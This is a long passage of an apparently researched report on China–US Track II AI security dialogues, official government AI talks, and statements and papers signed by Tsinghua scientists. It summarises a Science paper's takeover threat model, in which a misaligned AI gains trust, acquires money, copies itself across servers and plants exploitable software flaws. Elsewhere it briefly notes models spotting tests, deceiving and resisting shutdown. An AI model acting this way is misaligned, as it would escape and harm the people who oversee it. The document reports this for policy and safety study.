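Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Joe Biden, heads the American delegation. Ryan Hass, the director of Brookings' China centre, and R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at MIT, have also worked in government. Jacquelyn Schneider designs war games at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Meserole has since left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

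Da Wei and Xiao have taken part on the Chinese side, as have Dong Ting, who joined in 2023 through a working group on terminology, and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist at a Shanghai think tank. Xiao said in 2025 that the project could draw on nearly 30 experts in China and more than 20 in the United States, though not all of them came to every round.

Few of these people build AI systems, and they know more about how a commander might respond to a false warning than about how to train a model that never gives one. The scientists, in their own meetings, try to agree on a text that everyone can sign, but CISS and Brookings can count a round as useful if it clarifies a disagreement. Hass has said that they are not looking for the lowest common denominator.

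### Meeting on neutral ground

The delegations usually meet in a third country, though they met online during the Covid pandemic. They met in Munich in February 2024 and February 2025, around the time of the city's annual security conference, and in Dubai in November 2025. In September 2026, they met in the United States instead, in New York.

In her September article *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao explained the appeal of meeting in a third country. She wrote that Chinese and American researchers now have few chances to meet, and some worry that joining a technical discussion could make it harder to travel later. They may also fear trouble for their employers. On neutral ground, neither delegation needs a visa from the other's government.

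Privacy helped too. Meserole said the organisers agreed at the start to keep the talks out of public view, and they published nothing for a few years. He also gave some credit to dinners and side conversations. When the pandemic forced the group online, its members already knew one another.

### Memos and war games

In the early rounds, the delegations exchanged memos in advance on how each understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about the ways AI can fail. If American planners believe that China does not know how unreliable a system is, they may expect China to rush it into service and feel they have to do the same. A Chinese memo that describes the same failures removes that justification. Meserole said this had helped the teams argue against people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready. He did not name a weapon or policy that changed as a result, so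 it is hard to know how much influence the argument had.

Schneider introduced war games to get people away from prepared remarks. She began with short hypothetical cases, such as a disinformation campaign or an AI-enabled weapon going off by accident. One of the first cases involved nuclear weapons, and she found the group was ready to discuss it. She wrote the cases so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake, which meant neither delegation had to defend its own. Later, when the group met in person, Chinese and American experts played on the same teams.

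The delegations took turns proposing scenarios. According to Schneider, the differences between the proposals revealed what each delegation feared most. Lu said the games had clarified for him the trade-off between the better information AI can quickly give commanders and the uncertainty it adds, which can make a conflict escalate.

More than 30 people attended the Dubai round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers, ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, and discussed AI and nuclear weapons. The agenda had shifted somewhat from battlefield uses of AI towards the frontier AI risks that the IDAIS scientists discuss.

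### Two definitions for each term

The teams found early on that they did not share definitions of basic terms. Xiao said they were encouraged that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

In Munich in February 2024, CISS and Brookings began with six terms. Three were for kinds of military system: weapons systems in general, unmanned ones and autonomous weapons. The others were lethality, human-machine interaction, and autonomy and automation, which the teams treated as a single entry. For each term, the teams compared the definitions that their own governments' agencies had published, and did not try to write a single definition. They published a glossary that August. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, described the glossary as shared,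 but the teams share only the list of terms. Dong said the purpose was to understand "why we define things differently".

The United States and China have described autonomous weapons differently in official documents. A Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a 2018 paper for UN arms talks, China gave a much narrower description of lethal autonomous weapons. It listed five features, including that people have no control over the weapon while it carries out its task and no way to stop it once it has started. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but not under China's description. If the two governments agreed to ban autonomous weapons without agreeing on a definition, they could be committing to ban different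 weapons.

The method works best when both governments have published something to compare. Schneider said in 2025 that the United States had published its military AI policies, while the group was still waiting for similar documents from China. Comparisons may therefore draw on less material from the Chinese side.

The teams write their own definitions for newer terms. In Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In Dubai, they worked on terms about loss of control. By June 2026, they had published three reports on terminology. This pace is slow for a field that changes so quickly, but much faster than that of the nuclear glossary.

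Participants at the January 2025 event also differed over artificial general intelligence (AGI). Schneider described AGI as AI that can equal or surpass human thinking, and worried that leaders might let it decide when to go to war. Hass had noticed that the Chinese experts were more doubtful that AGI would arrive soon, or at all. Dong suggested that this was because Chinese philosophy tends to treat intelligence as something people keep building through experience and never complete, and because Chinese investors want quick returns, so start-ups concentrate on practical products.

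The first explanation seems too simple. Xiao pointed out that experts in China argue fiercely with each other about AGI, which would be surprising if they shared a common philosophy. By September 2026 she could also point to the heads of two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, who had recently discussed AGI in public. Schneider thought the definition of AGI mattered less than what leaders believe, since a leader who thinks a system is AGI may trust it with decisions whether or not experts agree.

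### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks and how to govern it internationally. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with Edelman, Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different ideas about the agenda and what they would achieve. The Biden administration did not hold another meeting.

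In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains the clearest commitment on military AI that the two countries have made to each other. It does not address either country's use of AI in the systems that warn of an attack or pass on orders.

Official talks then stopped for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would draw up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao of CISS expected a wider agenda than in 2024. In an AFP report carried by Malay Mail (2026), he suggested that the governments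 could also exchange views on problems such as youth unemployment.

Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. The first session was part of a round of trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cited China's commerce ministry. Bessent called the September meeting "very successful" in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

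Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced no formal agreement on AI, but both governments announced that they had set up a regular dialogue and would create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word except that the Chinese one is about "AI" and the American one is about "Super Intelligence (SI)".

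The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" to mean the same thing, but most researchers reserve that term for systems far more capable than people. An official who used the researchers' definition might think that an "SI incident" involving an ordinary model did not need reporting. The CISS and Brookings glossaries are meant to catch the kind of mismatch that the governments had created.

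Both announcements promised a further exchange by the end of November. On 11 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing models and a direct channel for warning of serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Six days later the session had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

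Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a session of the dialogue. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The new official dialogue met in September, but as of early December there was no clear public confirmation that its November session had taken place.

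### How much influence the experts have had

The CISS and Brookings teams discussed many of these subjects before the governments did. The table compares participants' claims with the public record.

| Official step | What participants claim | What is on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | The teams worked discreetly, partly to help the governments gain the confidence to talk directly. | The teams had met for more than four years, and Brookings suggested topics shortly before the talks. |
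| Nuclear agreement, November 2024 | Kahl said the teams were proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle they had agreed on. Forrest credited the glossary. | Brookings published the teams' agreement on the principle before the Geneva talks. |
| Decision to restart talks, May 2026 | No specific claim | Xiao and Sun called publicly for cooperation just before the summit. |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No specific claim | Xiao proposed emergency contact points about three weeks earlier. |

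The nuclear agreement is the strongest evidence that the dialogue may have influenced policy. In early 2024 Brookings reported that the two teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Biden and Xi adopted nearly the same principle months later. Kahl had only recently left the Pentagon and Hass had worked on China at the White House, so the American experts at least knew which officials to contact.

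But neither Kahl nor Forrest named an official who had used the teams' work. Forrest's claim about the glossary is also doubtful, because the experts had agreed on the nuclear principle before they published the glossary. Washington also had another source for the idea in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which had already promised to keep a human involved in decisions to use American nuclear weapons. The change in Lima was that China endorsed the idea too, so evidence of the teams' influence would have to come mainly from Beijing.

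*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from May 2026, instead credits the Geneva meeting with producing the nuclear agreement. This is hard to reconcile with Hass's description of Geneva, although a bad first meeting can still lead to useful work. Sun is more careful in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), writing only that the agreement followed the meeting.

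The Geneva meeting casts some doubt on the claim that the experts prepared the way for officials. Brookings had proposed that the governments discuss accidental escalation, attacks on hospitals and power grids, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes, but if Hass is right, the officials had not settled what the meeting was about. The experts may have made the meeting easier to arrange without much affecting how it went.

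Only timing links the dialogue to the 2026 decisions. Xiao's contact points resemble the incident channel, but many others had similar ideas. The IDAIS scientists had asked for incident reporting in 2024, and Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, proposed it in May 2026. New American models had also found software flaws that human experts had missed for decades, which was a simpler reason to act that spring.

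### Doubts about unofficial talks

Hass said he had met scepticism about Track II inside and outside government. The obvious objection is that the participants cannot deliver anything. A journalist at the January 2025 event asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared. Nobody answered at first, and then Schneider said no one in the dialogue could speak for either country's armed forces. Xiao admitted that political tension had limited progress and that new sanctions made the talks harder.

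Edelman replied that the lack of authority is useful because experts can test an idea, and governments can then take it up or deny any connection with it. He also said officials do not have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. He accepted that a Track II group can never claim better access than officials have, but hoped it could supply better ideas.

This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the dialogue's influence almost impossible to check. A government can use the experts' ideas without giving credit and deny having done so, so the experts can always suggest that this is what happened. Hass added that progress is "very jagged", with sudden advances after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. That may be true, but a long run of failures could be explained the same way.

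A stronger argument is that the experts kept meeting when officials did not. CISS and Brookings held at least three rounds between the Geneva meeting and the official session in September 2026, so each government could consult people who had spent years talking to the other side. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize-winning student essay, argues more broadly that joint research on AI governance grew even as cooperation on policy broke down.

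*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie commentary, called scepticism about official talks appropriate and said that earlier ones had "ended in failure", but argued that this time could be different. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites some former American officials who said that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably gains similar insight into the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but also to limit what they disclose.

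At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, said official talks mattered because they showed Chinese participants that the leadership approved. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think AI was ready for arms control, because the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the necessary data. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he preferred standards and guidelines.

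If the official dialogue becomes regular, CISS and Brookings will probably be less needed as a substitute for it. They may keep a role on military questions. The September session was part of trade talks, and Bessent's priorities were testing, incident alerts and non-state actors. Sun has advised the governments not to rush into detailed military talks, and has suggested that Track II groups first discuss whether to extend the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons.

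### Xiao Qian's case for cooperation without trust

Edelman said in July that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. Xiao developed a similar argument during 2026. She has little hope of ending the rivalry over AI, and in May she called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. But she argues that both countries could suffer from the same accidents, so they should cooperate on those even while they compete.

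She mainly fears that one government will mistake a malfunction for an attack. An AI system in one country might disrupt a power grid in the other without anyone having ordered it to. The second government would have little time to find out what had happened, and the less it trusted the first, the more likely it would be to assume an attack and retaliate. On this view, distrust is a reason to set up communication early, since there will be no time to do it in a crisis.

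Xiao sorted the possible work into three areas, borrowing the categories of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio:

- Misuse by non-state actors is where she saw the best chance of early progress. The governments could name types of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity.
- On malfunctions, a joint technical group could meet regularly to compare methods for testing models and reporting incidents.
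- Effects on society, such as harm to children or lost jobs, might be the easiest subject politically and would let both governments show goodwill.

She also described an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about frontier AI but only governments can manage a crisis between states. She thought that, until officials have more expertise, naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies would be more practical than building a full crisis system.

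Xiao criticised both governments. In her view, Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat and adding sanctions. She also thinks Beijing has never publicly set out what it wants from the talks, which leaves the United States to shape much of the agenda. Her criticism of Beijing is mild but notable because she holds senior posts at a Chinese state university.

She wrote that official talks require "a minimum level of mutual confidence" and suggested that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. In practice, this would constrain Washington more than Beijing, because Washington relies heavily on export controls.

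The contact points have a similar problem. If Chinese officials called to say that an attack on an American power grid was an accident, their American counterparts would have to decide whether to believe them, because a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to make that call. Technical evidence, such as records of what the AI system did, could help, but each government would have to reveal information it normally keeps secret.

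## Joint statements, papers and scientific reports

The CISS and Brookings teams keep most of their work private, but Yao, Zhang and Xue have put their names to public texts on the dangers of AI. Excluding the IDAIS statements, eight international texts published between 2023 and 2026 carry at least one of their names.

A name on such a text can mean several things. Someone who signs a one-sentence statement endorses only that sentence. A co-author of a scientific paper is responsible for the whole argument, including the parts other people wrote. An adviser to a report comments on a draft, and the writers are free to ignore the comments. Someone on the contributor list of a workshop report may have attended for a day and said very little. Counting all of these as support overstates what Chinese scientists have agreed to.

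### A sentence about extinction

The shortest text is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

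Zhang and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) names Zeng Yi, who studies AI and its ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as the third Chinese researcher among over 370 signatories. The published list also includes Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, so either TechNode missed him or he signed later. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact.

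The sentence does not call for any specific action. A signatory could think that the risk is small, that it is decades away, or that companies can handle it without new laws. This probably explains why the heads of competing companies could sign alongside people who wanted to restrain them. Zhang's signature shows that he thought the risk of extinction was worth taking seriously, which is notable for a former president of Baidu, but not what he wanted governments to do about it.

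### The paper in *Science*

Yao, Zhang and Xue answered that question five months later, in a paper they wrote with 22 others. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) first appeared that October, the month of the Ditchley Park meeting, and *Science* published it in May 2024. Yao is listed third, after Bengio and Hinton. The only other author at a Chinese institution was Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law.

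"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimated that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates would multiply the effective computing power of the largest training runs about tenfold a year. According to the paper, there was no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human ability, and people should take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical fields within that decade or the next. It estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

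They then explained how people could lose control of AI systems. Companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals on their own, and a system can end up with the wrong goal even if nobody means any harm. Developers train it with a reward signal that captures only part of what they want, so it may learn to satisfy the signal instead. The training data also cannot cover every situation, so the system may behave in unwanted ways in new ones.

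A capable system with the wrong goal would be hard to stop. It might win people's trust, acquire money, or copy itself across the world's servers as computer worms already do. It might also plant weaknesses in software it writes and exploit them later. The paper warned that the result could be a catastrophic loss of life, and even human extinction.

Part of the paper's argument does not depend on AI systems scheming against anyone. A company that pays people to check every decision its AI makes will be slower and have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Armies and governments face similar pressure. They could all hand over important decisions bit by bit, each for understandable reasons, until people can no longer take them back. This is perhaps the paper's most persuasive argument for readers who doubt that software can have dangerous goals.

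### What the authors wanted from companies and governments

The paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The Ditchley Park signatories had made almost the same demand, but the paper also set out what the money should fund, including ways to understand how models work inside, keep them honest when people cannot easily check their answers, and measure dangerous abilities.

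Until laws were ready, companies should make "if-then" commitments, stating in advance which safety measures they would take if they found a particular dangerous ability in one of their models. Independent experts would scrutinise these commitments.

The authors had a longer list for governments:

- Set up expert agencies that can act quickly, and concentrate on the few most powerful systems so that small, low-risk projects avoid unnecessary paperwork.
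- Require developers to register frontier systems and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and monitor the use of supercomputers.
- Give outside auditors access to the inner workings of a model from the start of development, with permission to train it further as part of their tests.
- Make developers legally responsible for harms that they could have foreseen and prevented.
- Be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, to halt it if worrying abilities appear, and to require security that can keep out state hackers.

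Many of these rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability, and would relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive could therefore support the same law, since those who think it is far off would not expect the strict rules to take effect soon.

The weakness is that somebody has to notice when a model reaches the threshold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because the ability may appear only in a slightly different setting or after further training. They therefore wanted wide safety margins, and wanted developers to present a safety case proving that their plans were safe, rather than leaving regulators to prove them unsafe. The IDAIS scientists also proposed safety cases in Venice later in 2024.

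The paper takes many more positions than the extinction statement, including that governments should be able to stop a company from developing a system. This matters most in Xue's case because he advises the Chinese government on AI rules. However, the recommendations are for governments in general, so Xue could defend all of them without saying whether China's current rules are adequate.

### Yao's warning in Shanghai

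On 4 July 2024, about six weeks after the paper appeared in *Science*, Yao spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that he warned that people had suddenly learned how to make "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and asked whether we could be sure of living with it. He said there was no question that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from people who misused them.

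After Ditchley Park, Yao had spoken only of working together as a global community. His Shanghai warning was far blunter, but it was conditional, and he was urging people to act rather than predicting that they would fail. He did not explain in the quoted remarks how a more powerful species would eliminate humans. The fuller reasoning is in the paper he had just co-written.

Yao said this in China, at the country's main AI event, which is important because some foreign observers may suspect that Chinese scientists express these fears only to please Western hosts. The statement does not seem to have harmed his standing. The next summer he helped host the IDAIS scientists in Shanghai and met the city's party secretary. According to MIRI, he warned in June 2025, shortly before that meeting, that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough.

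### Advising the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. It does not recommend policies. Yao and Zhang were among the 32 senior advisers to the first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, and among the 24 advisers to the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

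For the second edition, outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to the senior advisers, a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate", so the findings in either edition are not necessarily the opinions of Yao or Zhang. The contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". The advisers to both editions included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about catastrophic AI risk.

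A central idea in the 2026 edition is the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence of its harms arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues also found that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised when they were being tested. They narrowed the second edition to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to avoid repeating the work of the UN scientific panel.

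The Chinese government nominated Zeng, rather than anyone from Tsinghua, to the 2025 advisory panel. The 2026 edition lists China among the countries that nominated panel members but does not name the members. The United States had a nominee in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list, so it seems to have withdrawn from the process while China has stayed.

The writing groups for both editions included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI but nobody from Tsinghua. Yao and Zhang add to the report's authority and may well have improved it, but they did not decide its contents.

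### The Singapore Consensus

Xue and Zhang had more influence over Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They sat on the eight-member committee that planned the first draft. Experts discussed the document at a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. The organisers revised the draft after several rounds of comments from the attendees.

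The contributor list includes six other people from Tsinghua: Xu Wei, Huang Minlie, Li Xiaojian, Xu Rongwu, Wang Jingyu of I-AIIG, and Dong Ting. Dong is presumably the researcher who works on the glossary with Brookings. Chris Meserole, who helped start that dialogue, is also listed. They all contributed as individuals, and the list does not show who wrote passages and who only took part in the discussion.

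Song and colleagues left out policy research and divided the technical work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They argued that companies and countries should cooperate because they can share some safety research without losing much competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for the same customers but exchange safety information because a crash can damage confidence in both.

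Rivals can agree on a list of research topics like this one much more easily than on bans. An American company, a Chinese professor and an official from Singapore can all want better tests for dangerous abilities, even if they disagree about what should happen to a model that fails. The word "consensus" in the title therefore refers to agreement on what scientists should study, and is little evidence of which laws the contributors would support.

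Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, societies' ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because efforts to prevent harm were no longer enough by themselves. It estimated that open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The safeguards it proposed studying included filtering dangerous material out of training data, which Yao and Zhang had supported at the IDAIS meeting in London a month earlier.

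The Singapore document also said that AI behaviour that undermines human control had become a major practical problem for safety testing. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues had described some failures of this kind as known only from theory or laboratory experiments. The shift suggests that the evidence had grown stronger, but Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Xue worked on both texts, so the Singapore document is not an independent check on the paper.

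Tsinghua kept its seats on the 14-member steering committee in 2026, held by Yao, Zhang and Xue. Yao is listed under the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute rather than Tsinghua. Xu Wei was the only Tsinghua contributor outside the committee, compared with six in 2025. Contributors also came from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, none of which appears on the 2025 list. Several more came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of the three lead writers was from Concordia AI.

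### Two appeals in autumn 2025

The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both non-profits, organised it with Russell's centre at Berkeley. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) named Yao among more than 200 initial supporters. Its website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists over 300, including Zhang and Xue.

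The signatories urged governments to agree internationally on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but did not say where the lines should be. The organisers offer examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance, but do not ask signatories to endorse any of them. This makes the call easier to sign in China, where demanding an end to mass surveillance would mean criticising the state. The IDAIS scientists had been more specific in Beijing 18 months earlier. Governments now have less than a month to meet the deadline and will almost certainly miss it. Trump spoke against global AI rules when he met Xi in November.

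A month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released a much more demanding appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The statement has over 71,000 signatures.

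The Future of Life Institute's newsletter named Yao as a signatory. The evidence for Zhang is an Asia Business Daily report, *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, which names both men.

This statement is the strictest of the eight texts. The *Science* paper called for governments to be ready to halt development if they found dangerous abilities, whereas this statement calls for a ban first, to be lifted only after scientists and the public are satisfied. It does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or how regulators could recognise a project that was about to produce superintelligence. The second omission could affect Yao's College of AI, because foundational advances might make AI safer, more powerful, or both.

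Yao and Zhang also went further than their government. The official Chinese statements MIRI has collected include many appeals to keep AI under human control, but none to prohibit superintelligence.

### The names on each text

The table shows each person's role. A dash means the document does not name the person. "Not confirmed" applies to the three open appeals, which people could join after the launch, so a missing name there is weaker evidence that the person did not join.

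| | Yao | Zhang | Xue | Fu | Others at Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Not confirmed | Signed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Zhan Xianyuan signed |
| *Science* paper, 2023–24 | Author | Author | Author | – | – |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | – | – | – |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | – | – | – |
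| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | – | Planning committee | Planning committee | – | Six contributors |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Steering committee | Steering committee | Steering committee | – | Xu Wei contributed |
| Red lines call, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Signed | Signed, according to a newspaper | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

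Zhang is the most regular participant, although Yao gets more attention abroad. Fu is the most prominent person missing from the author and contributor lists. She signed three IDAIS statements, so she is willing to join scientists in public, but most of these projects called for researchers. Xiao Qian and Liu Yang, who now runs AIR, are also missing.

None of the texts commits Tsinghua itself. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's safety institute in Beijing and the company Z.ai signed the red lines call as organisations, but neither Tsinghua nor any of its institutes is listed as a signatory.

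### Whether they speak for Chinese scientists

Singer and colleagues describe the group behind CnAISDA, which includes Yao, Xue and Fu, as holding a minority position in Chinese AI policy. Most people who shape that policy care more about economic growth and competing with other countries.

The way organisers find participants also makes the group look larger than it is. Bengio was the first author of the *Science* paper, chaired both International AI Safety Reports and sat on both Singapore committees. Russell worked on all five as an author, adviser or committee member, and his centre helped organise the red lines call. Both men had founded IDAIS with Yao and Zhang. Organisers who need a Chinese scientist naturally invite one they already know, so Zhang's eight appearances are not separate signs of support from China.

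Still, these figures have standing in China. Yao is the country's only Turing Award winner, and Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Xue chaired the Chinese committee that published a set of ethical norms in 2021, which included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. He later led the drafting of a paper from several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. It appeared in July 2024, two months before the IDAIS scientists adopted the same phrase in Venice, so in this case the idea may have come to the international group from China.

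Singer and colleagues point to growing technical work by other Chinese researchers on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, and to a Chinese test of whether language models would help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, listed disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models. According to MIRI, it also discussed reports of models resisting shutdown.

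The signatures are therefore good evidence that a leading Chinese scientist can voice these fears and keep the respect of colleagues and officials. Because the signatories were invited, however, the lists cannot measure how many Chinese researchers share the fears. A survey of people working in Chinese laboratories and companies would be a much better way to find out.

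## The AI summits and China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Yao, Zhang and Xue signed the joint texts as individuals, but at the government summits on AI, which began in 2023, a minister or vice premier speaks for China. Tsinghua's scholars have mostly had a peripheral role at these summits. However, at a side event in Paris in February 2025, they launched CnAISDA, which now represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes.

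### Four summits

The first summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused mainly on the worst risks from frontier AI. The invitation to China was controversial, but a vice minister of science and technology attended with a delegation of academics, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from DigiChina, a Stanford University project. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The article does not name the academics or indicate whether any came from Tsinghua.

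Chinese representatives also went to the Seoul summit in May 2024. China did not join the countries that promised there to build a network of AI safety institutes, but the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary commitments for developers. Signatories agreed to set risk thresholds and to act when a model reached one. Tsinghua's clearest link to the summit is Professor Tang Jie, who was Zhipu's chief scientist.

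Xi Jinping sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit in February 2025 as his special representative. China joined more than 60 signatories of the final statement, which was mostly about developing AI, while the United States and Britain declined to sign, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. At the Delhi summit a year later, Vice Minister Chen Jiachang addressed the main session and presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles from 2023. People from Tsinghua's policy institute attended working groups and side events, as I-AIIG (2026) reported.

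| Summit | Who represented China | Known Tsinghua involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A vice minister of science and technology, with academics | None confirmed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Government representatives | Tang Jie's company signed the developers' commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Yao, Xue, Tang and the law professor Shen Weixing spoke at an official side event, and Fu Ying spoke at a side event |
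| Delhi, February 2026 | Vice Minister Chen Jiachang | I-AIIG staff joined working groups and side events |

People from Tsinghua attended the Paris and Delhi summits as experts, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they negotiated for the government. They could do more in the meetings around the summits, where the safety institutes were forming their own group.

### Rival bids for a Chinese institute

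*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with no power to regulate. Their main job is to test advanced models, for example to see whether one could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also do research and help develop standards.

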